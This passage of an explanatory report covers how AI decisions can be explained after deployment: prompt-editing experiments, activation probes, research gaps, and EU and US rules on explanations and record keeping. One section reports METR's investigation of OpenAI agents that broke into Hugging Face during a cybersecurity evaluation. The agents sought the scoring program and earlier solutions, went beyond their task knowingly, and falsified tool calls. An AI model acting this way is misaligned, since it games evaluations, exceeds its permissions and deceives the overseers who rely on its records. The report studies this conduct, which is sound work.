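Karvonen and colleagues test explanations by experiment. Their program, CHIVE, draws 30 responses to each prompt and has an investigating model look for unexpected behaviour. The investigator then makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each one. An independent judge model reviews how well the results support the proposed cause. The written explanation may miss other causes, so the researchers do not treat it as the truth. However, anyone can repeat the measurements.

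A full investigation costs $1–2. Investigating 1,000 decisions a day would cost the lender $1,000–2,000 daily, but investigating ten disputed decisions would cost only $10–20. Investigating models at less than a tenth of the price also succeeded.

The researchers then trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved substantially, including on prompts from a different source and on the hint test, which was not part of their training. This is a better sign than success on hints alone. Karvonen and colleagues cite, for example, a method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points on hints but only two on a broader set of questions.

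But the customer wants to know why the system refused her, and a prediction about the effect of someone else's proposed edit doesn't tell her. Training models to give open-ended explanations produced weaker and mixed results. For now, the lender would do better to treat the model's explanation as a hypothesis to test. If the model gives a gap in employment as the reason, the lender can remove the gap from a copy of the application and see how often the decision changes.

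### Detecting a behaviour from the model's activations

Activations are the numbers a neural network computes as it processes an input. A probe is a small classifier that looks for a chosen pattern in them, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. Since the model computes its activations anyway, running a probe adds almost no computation.

The clearest example on live traffic comes from Google DeepMind. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report that their findings informed the use of probes to detect misuse in versions of Gemini that serve the public. The simplest probe they tested gives each token a score and takes the average:

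$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w\cdot x_j$$

where *x*ⱼ holds the activations for token *j*, and *w* holds the weights the probe has learned.

Averaging a probe's token scores works badly on long inputs. If a suspicious passage has ten tokens that score 5 each and all other tokens score −1, the average is 2 in a request of 20 tokens but −0.94 in a document of 1,000 tokens, where the probe misses the passage. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed probes that use the highest-scoring tokens or short passages.

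Their best probes performed about as well as a language model reading the same requests, with less than one ten-thousandth of the computation. They also combined the two, relying on the probe when its score was very high or very low and on a language model otherwise. Using the language model for 8% of requests gave fewer errors than either method alone, although the margin of error was wide. Unfamiliar kinds of input remained a problem. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) notes that developers almost always train probes on artificial conversations, because real examples of the behaviour they want to detect are scarce.

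When a probe blocks a request, somebody may also want that decision explained. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes and ran each under different hardware settings. The probes were stable overall, but changes in accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine. For example, if 30 of 1,000 verdicts go from right to wrong and 20 go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by one percentage point although 5% of the verdicts have changed. A user could therefore get a different verdict on the same request only because the settings changed.

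A probe detects a behaviour but does not explain it. The operator may be able to find the passage that triggered the alert, but that passage explains the probe's output, not the language model's.

Other tools are meant to describe what activations represent. Karvonen and colleagues tested three of them: sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features with short labels; natural-language autoencoders, which describe them in sentences; and activation oracles, which answer questions about them. A predictor model read a conversation and judged whether a proposed edit would change the target model's behaviour. It predicted no better with any of the tools than with the conversation alone.

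The result held for two target models and for predictors from three companies. Karvonen was also the lead author of the work on activation oracles, so the finding goes against his own method. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever linked them. For edits that changed the behaviour, descriptions from the natural-language autoencoder stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

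The same kinds of tools helped in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to hide a quirk and investigators tried to find it, so they may still be useful for audits. But an unusual trait deliberately trained into a model may be easier to find than the cause of an ordinary mistake.

### Explaining behaviour from records

An action log lists each tool the system used, what it sent and what came back. If the log shows that the lender's system looked up customer 4017 instead of customer 4071, it may explain a wrong refusal better than the model's reasoning does. Such logs are hard to keep because one request can pass through several companies' computers. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure among the unsolved problems of monitoring.

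The largest public attempt to explain AI behaviour from records followed a break-in in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps using tools. OpenAI was evaluating the agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym, and they were not serving customers at the time.

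Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents exchanged on an unauthorised message board, and on about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and raw reasoning. Around 700 agents joined the attack.

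To study motives, the investigators had AI systems label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several motives.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program scoring their tasks, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
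| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents were motivated mainly by the scoring program, and about 30% by solutions or earlier attempts. METR cautions that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the benchmark. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the expected answers anyway, yet they kept looking for information about the scoring program. Their actions alone would not have explained why, but their reasoning showed that they believed the program would read their transcripts and reject an answer they had obtained improperly. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented that check. The reasoning also showed that many agents recognised the attack as outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

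These conclusions depend on imperfect records. Most transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, and about 7% contained tool calls that the agents had deliberately falsified. The falsifications METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out successful tampering elsewhere. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the timing.

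Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although that model had taken part in the incident. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no sign that it had lied but were not confident they would have noticed. They did not have time to check the motive labels in detail, so the figure of 97 is less certain than it looks.

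OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR states that the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions.

The investigators could not run experiments on the main model involved to test the motives, because OpenAI had deactivated it. Otherwise, they might have told new agents that nobody would read their transcripts and checked whether fewer joined a simulated attack. They also did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate how the motives behind the most serious ones arose. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI now scrutinises its agents' reasoning, tool use and actions more closely.

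A lender can similarly lose the chance to experiment if its provider changes or retires the model. When a customer disputes a refusal, the lender should therefore promptly check that the endpoint has not changed since the decision and then test the likely causes.

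## Which research on explanation after deployment has been called for, and how much has been done?

By 2021, researchers had proposed dozens of research directions for explainable AI, including eleven for the period after deployment. Two documents from 2026, a review by researchers at Lund University and a report from the US standards agency NIST, make it possible to check progress since then. They also contain newer requests for research, many from people who run AI systems.

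### Eleven directions from 2021

Saeed and Omlin searched eight databases for surveys of explainable AI that discussed open problems. They finished the search in February 2021 and added eight papers that were not surveys. They combined the problems raised in these 58 papers into 39 points, of which 16 are general and the rest concern design (two), development (ten) and deployment (eleven). The table groups the deployment points by aim and gives the number of papers that raised each one.

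| Aim | Direction | Example of the work called for | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent harm | Privacy | Explain decisions without exposing people in the training data | 2 |
| | Security | Explain a model without helping people copy or attack it | 4 |
| | Safety | Warn users when the model is unsure | 3 |
| Communicate better | Human-machine teaming | Let users ask follow-up questions | 10 |
| | Ontologies | Use formal maps of a field's concepts in explanations | 1 |
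| | Machine-to-machine explanation | Measure whether one program does better after another explains something to it | 3 |
| | XAI as a service | Generate explanations automatically for any model | 1 |
| Explain particular kinds of system | Explainable agency | Have robots and software agents give reasons for their actions | 1 |
| | Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Test explanations on real problems instead of toy ones | 4 |
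| | Planning | Explain what a planner observed that led to its choice | 2 |
| | Recommendation | Explain why a system recommended one item over another | 2 |

These numbers are small compared with the 23 papers that supported one of the general points, the need for agreed definitions and measures. Only 27 of the 58 papers contributed to the deployment directions, and some of those are counted several times. The numbers also reflect what survey writers chose to discuss, which is a poor guide to what matters most in practice.

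Some of this research was already under way. Doctor XAI used an ontology of medical knowledge to explain a model's diagnosis predictions. Some tools that build models automatically, such as H2O AutoML, also generated explanations for them. Privacy was harder because people may want their data deleted, while an organisation that wants to use its training data to justify decisions has to keep that data at least until it stops using the system. Anonymising the data is only a partial solution, since more detailed records make people easier to identify.

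Neither monitoring nor retirement has its own heading, and neither has one in *XAIR*, a later review of reviews whose sections run from requirement analysis to deployment. A review of reviews can easily miss a new topic because it relies on earlier surveys. This may explain why monitoring has no heading, since much of the work on it is recent. It is a less convincing explanation for retirement, since organisations were switching off software long before 2021.

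Saeed and Omlin list the two proposals closest to this topic under other headings, and both come from a 2020 paper by Naiseh and colleagues on explaining recommendations. The proposal under safety is for explanations that change over time and take account of what the user has already been told. The one under recommendation is for a digital archive from which people could retrieve explanations long afterwards, to support accountability as well as users' trust. Most research at the time dealt with explanations that users see while working on a task.

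The first proposal could help the lender's applicant. After the lender updated its background data, her income contribution went from −2 to +2 although her income had not changed. Software that took the earlier explanation into account could tell her that her income was the same and the lender was now comparing her with poorer applicants, rather than just sending her the new number. Somebody would have to have kept the earlier explanation, so evolving explanations depend on some kind of archive.

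### What researchers studied from 2020 to 2025

*The role of explainability throughout the MLOps lifecycle*, the Lund University review, is a scoping review, which maps a field without grading the quality of each study. The researchers searched Google Scholar for papers from 2020 to 2025 and screened the first ten pages of results for each query. They kept 219 peer-reviewed papers and sorted them into three phases: data handling, model development and deployment. They excluded preprints, where much machine learning research first appears, so a category with no papers suggests neglect but does not prove that nobody has done the work.

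The papers are concentrated in a few areas. The review lists 30 on decision support and 25 on clustering (grouping similar records without labels), compared with 21 on all of model development. It discusses only one logging system, which learns what a program should record but could not fully explain its choices.

Much of the research on monitoring uses models to monitor other systems, rather than checking the models themselves. The review describes 16 studies of anomaly detection, in which a model monitors, for example, a ship's engine or a district heating system, and an explanation shows why it raised an alarm. The explanation helps engineers find faults in that system but does not show whether the model still works. The review describes only eight studies of drift and other silent failures, two of which present versions of the same method, XPE.

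The review's research agenda has three parts. The first is to connect the stages of a system's life. Most of the papers cover only one stage. A monitor may show that a feature has suddenly lost importance, but researchers rarely describe how to use that finding to collect new data or retrain the model. One of the few exceptions is a 2022 study by Tomar and colleagues, who used explanations to choose between forecasting models as new data arrived.

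The second part is to test the explanations themselves. Researchers often measured how robust or fast an explanation method was, but many assumed that its explanations matched the model. User studies mostly tested whether people understood an explanation, and less often whether they could act on it or correct the model. Few studies combined technical tests with user tests. The review also found that researchers rarely tested explanations of drift while the data was changing, which is when an operator would need them. This supports the case for studies like Ozechi's, which measured fidelity over four periods of fraud data.

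The third part is to make explanations usable as evidence of compliance. The review describes most of the explanations in the papers it covers as "ephemeral", because somebody reads them but nobody stores them. It calls for explanations that an organisation can log, trace and audit. This resembles the archive proposed in 2020, but is meant more to satisfy auditors than to help the people affected.

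The life cycle in the review has no retirement phase. It is a loop in which findings from deployment lead back to data handling and retraining. This describes a healthy system well, but it leaves out how a system is retired and what should then happen to its stored explanations.

### What practitioners asked for

Rao and colleagues approached the subject from the side of monitoring, with a focus on generative AI. In April and May 2025 they held three workshops, one with 33 experts from US federal agencies, one with 26 invited outside experts and one with 157 members of a NIST consortium. The report thanks about 200 outside experts. They also reviewed 87 papers and sorted the comments and findings into six categories of monitoring:

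- **Functionality**: whether the system still works as intended.
- **Operations**: whether the service runs consistently.
- **Human factors**: how people interact with the system and whether they find it transparent.
- **Security**: whether people can attack or misuse it.
- **Compliance**: whether it follows laws and other rules.
- **Large-scale impacts**: how it affects people more widely.

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and security a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that human factors may therefore be underexplored. The evidence is fairly loose, since it comes from notes on what participants chose to mention, and a problem can be serious without coming up often. Still, it fits the findings from fraud analysts and clinicians, where the difficulty was often in how people used an explanation rather than in how the software produced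 it.

Explanations could help with some of the problems that participants raised. One participant asked how to detect when a model becomes stale, and others mentioned the lack of reliable outcomes to check it against. Before outcomes arrive, comparing attributions can show which features have shifted, although it cannot detect pure concept drift. Another participant asked how drift monitoring changes when a team responds to problems more quickly. This matters for attribution monitors because each retraining requires new reference attributions.

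Participants also wanted to see more of what happens inside a system. One asked, "If harm arises, is there some way to backtrack?" An explanation could help if the organisation had kept enough information about the decision. But no explanation method can make up for missing access. The report cites an exercise in which several teams tried to find a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without it failed. Organisations that rent a model from a provider usually lack this access too.

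Explanations could help with human factors problems, but their use also needs monitoring. Participants wanted to know how people change their behaviour as they get used to a system. They doubted that they could learn this from pop-up surveys, because most people ignore surveys and those who answer tend to be unhappy. They also thought organisations made too little use of telemetry, the data that software automatically collects about its use. For example, a lender could record how often loan officers open an explanation and how often they then overrule the score. If the share of cases in which they opened it fell from 60% to 5% over a year, the lender would know that explanations no longer played much part in decisions, but would still have to find out whether the officers had learned to do without them or had given up on them.

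Explanations depend on logging, and better explanation methods can't recover a query that nobody logged. When a system runs on many computers, delays between them make it impossible to capture the state of every agent at the same instant.

The end of a system's use appears only as an open question. Rao and colleagues quote a paper's question about when developers should stop re-evaluating a model, and whether they should stop once it is no longer deployed. They also report a participant's point that developers cannot retract open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The original developer can stop supporting such a model, but other people can keep using it, so it may have no clear retirement date.

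### The three agendas side by side

The table compares the main requests with the work described so far. The last column relies partly on the gaps that the Lund review found, so some of the work that appears to be missing may exist in preprints or inside companies.

| Need | Called for by | Now in use | Tried only on benchmarks, past data or in small studies | Apparently untried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
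| Detecting and explaining drift | Lund review; Rao and colleagues | Amazon's monitor for attribution rankings | Classifiers that compare old and new attributions; XPE | A long trial on a live system that counts missed faults and false alarms |
| Checking that explanations stay accurate | Lund review | None found | Fidelity tests on successive periods of fraud data | Continuous checks on a running system's explanations |
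| Adapting explanations to users | Saeed and Omlin | Follow-up questions to language models | Systems that learn from users' corrections | Explanations that account for what the same person was told before |
| Explaining agents | Saeed and Omlin; Rao and colleagues | Monitoring of agents' actions and written reasoning | Editing prompts to test possible causes | Explanations that follow one task through several companies' systems |
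| Protecting privacy | Saeed and Omlin; Rao and colleagues | Summaries of chatbot use that leave out individuals | Attacks that use explanations, and defences against them | Long-term tests of whether protected explanations remain useful at work |
| Keeping explanations for later | Saeed and Omlin; Lund review | Logs of inputs, outputs and actions | A system that learns what to log | A study of how people use old explanations |
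| Explaining decisions after retirement | Nobody directly | Rules on keeping a retired system's records | None found | A test of whether an organisation can still explain an old decision |

Researchers have made the most progress on problems they can study with a public dataset within months, such as drift detection and privacy attacks. Most of the untried items need a running system, the same users over a long period, or both.

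### Why the gaps remain

One obstacle is that companies don't share production data, the records of real decisions. Rao and colleagues describe several reasons for this. Activity logs can contain personal data that a company may not legally share without consent, and contracts with business customers can forbid sharing. Each company may also have only part of the information, because one develops the model, another hosts it and a third builds the application. Researchers therefore often use public datasets on credit or income. These are fine for testing a drift detector, but they include no cases of people asking about a refusal a year later.

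Saeed and Omlin list seven kinds of cost that explanations can bring, including design work, storage of audit logs and slower product launches. A less obvious one is the loss of flexibility when an explanation that an organisation has already given no longer suits its circumstances. For example, a lender that has told thousands of people they were refused mainly because of missed payments may find it awkward to change its criteria. Yet Saeed and Omlin list only one of their 58 papers as calling for research on the economics of explanation, so organisations have little evidence to help them weigh these costs against the benefits.

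Monitoring adds costs, especially when people have to review the results or when an agent's task is long. Participants in the NIST workshops also found it hard to hire and train people who could do the work. Getting approval can delay research on users. One participant said that an organisation could take months to approve studies that were exempt from the usual rules on human subjects. The model might also change repeatedly during a study of how people use explanations over several years.

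Incentives discourage the same kind of study. According to the Lund review, academic researchers gain more from a new method than from making existing methods work together. Specialists in data, machine learning and operations tend to work separately and have no standard format for passing explanations from one tool to the next. The benefits of long-term oversight are also hard to measure, which makes research on them hard to publish. One workshop participant said that building monitoring features requires customers' support, because customers otherwise have no incentive to pay for them. Others pointed out that organisations have little reason to report incidents and may prefer to keep unfavourable information private.

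These incentives are probably weakest for retired systems. The budget and the team often move to the replacement, and stored explanations mainly benefit people who want to challenge old decisions. A company may even see the archive as evidence against itself. Companies are therefore unlikely to fill the gap unless a regulator, a court or an important customer asks them to.

Some of the neglect is reasonable. Saeed and Omlin note that explanations are unnecessary when mistakes have no serious consequences, or when people have studied and tested a problem thoroughly enough to trust the system, as with sorting post by postal code. Storing ten years of explanations for a postal sorter would be wasteful. The case for keeping explanations is much stronger for loans, medical decisions and benefits, where a person may have good reason to question a decision later.

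A lender could start with a fairly cheap study. It could keep the explanations for one year's refusals and compare them with the new explanations given when those people applied again. It could count how often the main reason had changed although the applicant's circumstances had not, and ask a sample of applicants whether they understood why it had changed. The study would need no new explanation method, and the lender could publish the totals without releasing anyone's records.

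## What explanations does the law require, and for how long?

In the European Union, two laws entitle people to an explanation of certain automated decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. The AI Act followed in 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act sets a deadline for requesting an explanation. Other rules determine how long companies must keep the logs and documents that an explanation would draw on, and those periods can end before a person asks.

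### A refused phone contract in Austria

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a purely automated decision significantly affects them. The leading case on this right began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman, known as CK in the proceedings, a contract that cost €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. That company gave CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. When the Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to disclose more, it replied that its method was a trade secret.

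An Austrian court ruled for CK in October 2019, but the company gave her no further information, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. The court that heard her next complaint noticed that the score CK had received indicated very good credit, yet she had been refused based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. The company seemed to have explained a different calculation from the one that decided her case.

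That court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted CK to get a list of scores the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

The court then referred the matter to Luxembourg, which led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The judges recognised a genuine right to an explanation, both of how the automated procedure works and of the result it produced. The company has to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", concisely and in plain language. The judgment also gives some guidance on what is sufficient:

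- A complex formula is not enough on its own, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible.
- The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used.
- The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it.
- For a credit profile, a national court could accept information on how far different data would have changed the result.

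The last point describes a counterfactual explanation, such as telling the lender's applicant that she would have received the loan with one fewer missed payment. The feature attribution of −4.5 for missed payments would be harder to defend on its own, because she would need to know the baseline to understand it. But the judges wrote only that a national court "could" accept a counterfactual, so a lender cannot assume that one will always be enough. If the lender had used somebody else's payment record, the applicant could find out through another part of Article 15, which entitles her to see the data itself.

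The words "actually applied" in effect require an explanation to be faithful to how the decision was made. They also seem to rule out an explanation computed from a later version of the model, although the judges did not have to consider retraining.

A company that wants to withhold a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the expert's list of scores. If CK could not see some of the information, she would have to rely on the authority or the court to check that the explanation she received was true. The judges also found that EU law does not allow an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

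The judgment came more than five years after the Austrian ruling, and the Austrian court still had to apply it. A company that had deleted its records of CK's score in 2019 would have struggled to explain what it had actually applied. The GDPR sets no fixed period for keeping such records and generally requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need.

### Decisions that involve a person

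The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but at many lenders a loan officer sees the score and then decides. Article 86 of the AI Act is meant for such cases. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, it applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes systems used for recruitment, education and the credit scoring of individuals. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right does not cover critical infrastructure systems, which are also listed in Annex III.

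The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The lender could write, "Our system scored you 2 out of the 5 points needed, mainly because of two missed payments. A loan officer checked your file and confirmed the refusal." This explains the whole procedure, including the loan officer's review, and does not require a feature attribution.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and EU or national law can make exceptions. The Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023 narrowed the article's scope in advance by treating a credit score as an automated decision in itself if the lender relies heavily on it. The GDPR right therefore covers many cases in which an employee formally approves what the score recommends. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, published an opinion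 arguing that Article 86 may have limited practical impact because it overlaps with the GDPR.

The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation must enable consumers to challenge a decision effectively. The article requires only "clear and meaningful" explanations, but a recital in the Act's preamble supports BEUC by calling for an explanation that gives people a basis for exercising their rights. No court has yet had to decide how much detail that requires.

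### Which rules apply from when

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, postponed many duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new date depends on whether a system is high-risk under Annex III, which covers uses such as credit scoring, or Annex I, which covers products such as medical devices.

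| Articles | Subject | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 19, 26 | Recording and keeping logs | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 18 | Keeping documents | Same |
| 20 | Correcting, withdrawing or recalling a system | Same |
| 72, 73 | Monitoring and reporting serious incidents | 2 August 2026 |
| 79 | Authorities' powers over systems that present a risk | 2 August 2026 |
| 86 | Explaining individual decisions | 2 August 2026 |

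The dates in the last three rows follow from the general starting date in the amended Article 113, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) that the Omnibus changed only the dates it specifically addressed.

On paper, the right to an explanation took effect 16 months before the duty to keep logs for systems like the lender's. But the right's practical effect before December 2027 is doubtful, because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems and the Omnibus also postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk.

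Article 111 also exempts providers and deployers of high-risk systems from the Act if the system was on the market before the relevant date, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this means a lender still using a scoring system from 2026 might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, although it would still have duties under the GDPR. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

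According to the preamble to the Omnibus, the exemption depends on the date of the first unit. If one lender bought the system in November 2027, a second lender can buy the same type and model in 2029 and still be exempt, provided the design has not changed. The exemption does not specify whether monthly retraining counts as a significant change of design. A lender that relies on it would need a good record of what each retraining changed.

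### What companies must keep

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically "over the lifetime of the system". The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system. The AI Act lists minimum log contents, such as the input data that led to a match, only for remote biometric identification. A compliant log for a credit scoring system might therefore lack the applicant's income, the model version or any explanation.

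Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Deployers have a similar duty under Article 26, as aai-institute's *Record keeping* explains. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law requires, so their period may be longer.

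The period for documents is much longer. As set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*, providers must keep the following for ten years after they market the system or put it into service:

- the technical documentation
- the documentation of the provider's quality management
- any decisions and other documents from the independent bodies that assess systems, including their approvals of changes
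- the declaration that the system conforms to EU law.

These documents cover how the system works in general, how the provider tested it and how it has changed, but not individual decisions. The provider keeps them for national authorities, so Article 18 gives the lender's applicant no right to read them. But the Omnibus lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain them through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. If a provider goes out of business during the ten years, national law determines how the documents remain available.

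### Marketed in March 2028, retired in March 2033

Suppose a software company markets a credit scoring system in March 2028, and a lender buys it and uses it for five years. The company is the provider and the lender is the deployer. In February 2033, the lender refuses an applicant partly because of her score. The lender retires the system a month later, and in 2034 the applicant asks for the reasons.

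| Date | Event | What the AI Act requires somebody to keep |
|---|---|---|
| March 2028 | The company markets the system | Documents, for the next ten years |
| February 2033 | The lender refuses the applicant | Documents, and the log of her case for at least six months |
| March 2033 | The lender retires the system | No change |
| August 2033 | Six months have passed since the refusal | Documents, and her log only if its purpose or another law requires it |
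| 2034 | The applicant asks for the reasons | Documents |
| March 2038 | Ten years have passed since marketing | Nothing under Article 18 |

In 2034, the company must still have the technical documentation, but the lender may have deleted all records of how the system scored this applicant. An inspector could then find out how the system generally treated missed payments, but not whether it had counted this applicant's correctly.

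The log of a refusal from April 2028 could be gone by October 2028, more than four years before the system is retired. The lender might then still be able to run the same model again on the applicant's data, but that may no longer be possible once it has retired the system.

Retiring a system does not change the ten-year period. If the lender had retired the system in 2029, the company would still have to keep the documents until 2038. If the lender used it until 2040, the period would end two years before the system was retired. A provider still supporting the system would need the documentation anyway, because the Act separately requires providers to keep that documentation up to date.

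Six months may be too short a time to keep a credit system's logs, even under the Act's own wording, because the period has to suit the system's purpose. If the system helps decide on loans, and people can dispute those decisions for years, a lender could reasonably keep the logs for as long as a dispute remains possible. But data protection law limits how long the lender may hold personal data.

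If the system in the example were instead an Annex I system, such as software in a medical device, the rules on logs and documents would not yet apply to it in March 2028. Article 111 could exempt it even after they start to apply.

The Omnibus allows the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, to order companies to explain their systems and to retain any data and documents it needs to check their compliance. These powers mainly cover systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them, with exceptions that include many systems provided by financial institutions. The AI Office has five years from an infringement to impose a fine, but the minimum retention period for logs is six months, so a company may have deleted relevant logs before it receives an order to retain them.

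### Faults, withdrawals and serious incidents

Some systems are retired because they break the law. Article 20 requires a provider that has reason to think its system does not comply to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately, and to inform the companies that distribute and use it. Withdrawal stops a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market, but does not by itself stop a lender that already has the system from using it. Recall is meant to end that use by returning the system to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling it.

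Under Article 79, a market surveillance authority can examine a system that presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system does not comply, the authority can require corrective action within at most 15 working days. If the company does nothing, the authority can restrict or ban the system.

Under Article 72, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers*, providers must collect and analyse data on the performance of their systems "throughout their lifetime", including data from deployers. A deployer that thinks a system presents a risk must inform the provider and the authority, and stop using it.

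Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers usually have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but less time for deaths and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Until they have informed the authorities, they must not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

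This last rule protects the evidence needed for an explanation. If the lender's model had discriminated against an ethnic group, an engineer might want to retrain it at once, which could destroy the best evidence of the cause. But none of these articles requires the lender to reopen earlier decisions or write to people who were refused loans under a recalled system.

### Duties after a system's last day

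The AI Act has no article on retirement and does not define a system's lifetime. The ten-year period for keeping documents clearly continues after retirement, and so does the minimum period for keeping logs recorded shortly before it. It is less certain whether other duties continue.

| Article | What the text provides | What readers have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Logging over the system's lifetime | When the lifetime ends |
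| 20 | Action on a non-compliant system that the provider has marketed | Whether users of a retired system must hear about a fault found later |
| 72 | Monitoring throughout the lifetime | Whether monitoring ends with the last use |
| 73 | Reports of serious incidents, with deadlines that run from awareness | Whether an incident discovered after retirement counts |
| 86 | An explanation, with no time limit | Whether the right survives retirement and the deletion of logs |

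Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, asserts that the lifetime in Article 12 ends when the system is decommissioned, not when a contract changes hands or a database moves. This reading is sensible, but the Act does not say this, and the company sells related products. Even if the reading is correct, it does not determine how long records must be kept, because Article 12 covers what a system must be able to record, while Articles 19 and 26 set the retention period.

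The same reading of "lifetime" in Article 72 would allow monitoring to stop with the last use. The purpose given in the European Commission's *Recital 155* fits this reading, since monitoring is meant to help providers improve their systems and correct them in time. But if the software company still supplies the system to other lenders, the system's lifetime would hardly end when one lender retires it. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so the provider must keep it for ten years, but Article 18 does not mention the data that the monitoring produced. The Commission must publish guidance on these plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027, and could use it to say what should happen at retirement.

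The wording of Article 73 gives some support to a duty to report that continues after retirement. Suppose an audit in 2034 finds that the retired system had unlawfully disadvantaged women. The provider marketed the system, the breach occurred, and the deadline runs from the day the provider learns of it. Nothing in the article limits the duty to systems still in use. But the authority can no longer order a repair, and a provider might argue that the article is meant for continuing risks.

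Article 86 gives the right to an explanation to anyone subject to a qualifying decision. A lender's refusal remains a decision after the lender retires the system, so the more natural reading is that the applicant can still ask for an explanation. The lender could argue that it is no longer a deployer because it has stopped using the system, but this would let any company escape its duty by switching the system off. The case is harder if the lender has lawfully deleted the log, because the Act does not specify whether the lender must reconstruct the decision, give a general answer or admit that it no longer knows.

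### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US credit law largely avoids this problem by requiring lenders to record their reasons at the time of the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses credit, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. "You did not reach the required score" is not specific enough. The lender must keep the application, the information it used and any written statement of reasons for 25 months after the notice, or generally 12 months for business credit. Lenders should check the current text of the regulation for amendments.

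If the applicant refused in February 2033 had lived in the United States, her lender would have had to keep these records until March 2035. She could have asked in 2034 and received an answer from the file. Regulation B does not require the lender to keep the model, so the lender might be unable to test whether the stated reasons were right.

The official interpretation of Regulation B requires the reasons a lender gives to describe accurately the factors it actually considered or scored, which is again a requirement of fidelity. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or tell her what to change, so she may learn only that "income" was a reason.

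The interpretation also suggests two ways to choose the reasons from a credit score. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The choice of average can change which reasons the lender gives, much as the choice of background data can change a SHAP explanation.

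In the lender's formula, the applicant receives 8 points for income and −6 for missed payments. The averages for all applicants are 10 and −1.5, so she falls short by 2 points on income and 4.5 on missed payments. Suppose that applicants who just pass have an average income of 55,000 and two missed payments, which gives them 11 and −6. She falls short of them only on income, by 3 points. The main reason for her refusal is therefore missed payments when she is compared with all applicants, but income when she is compared with those who just pass. Regulation B permits both methods. As with SHAP, a comparison with people who got the loan is probably more useful to her.

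### New guidance for US banks
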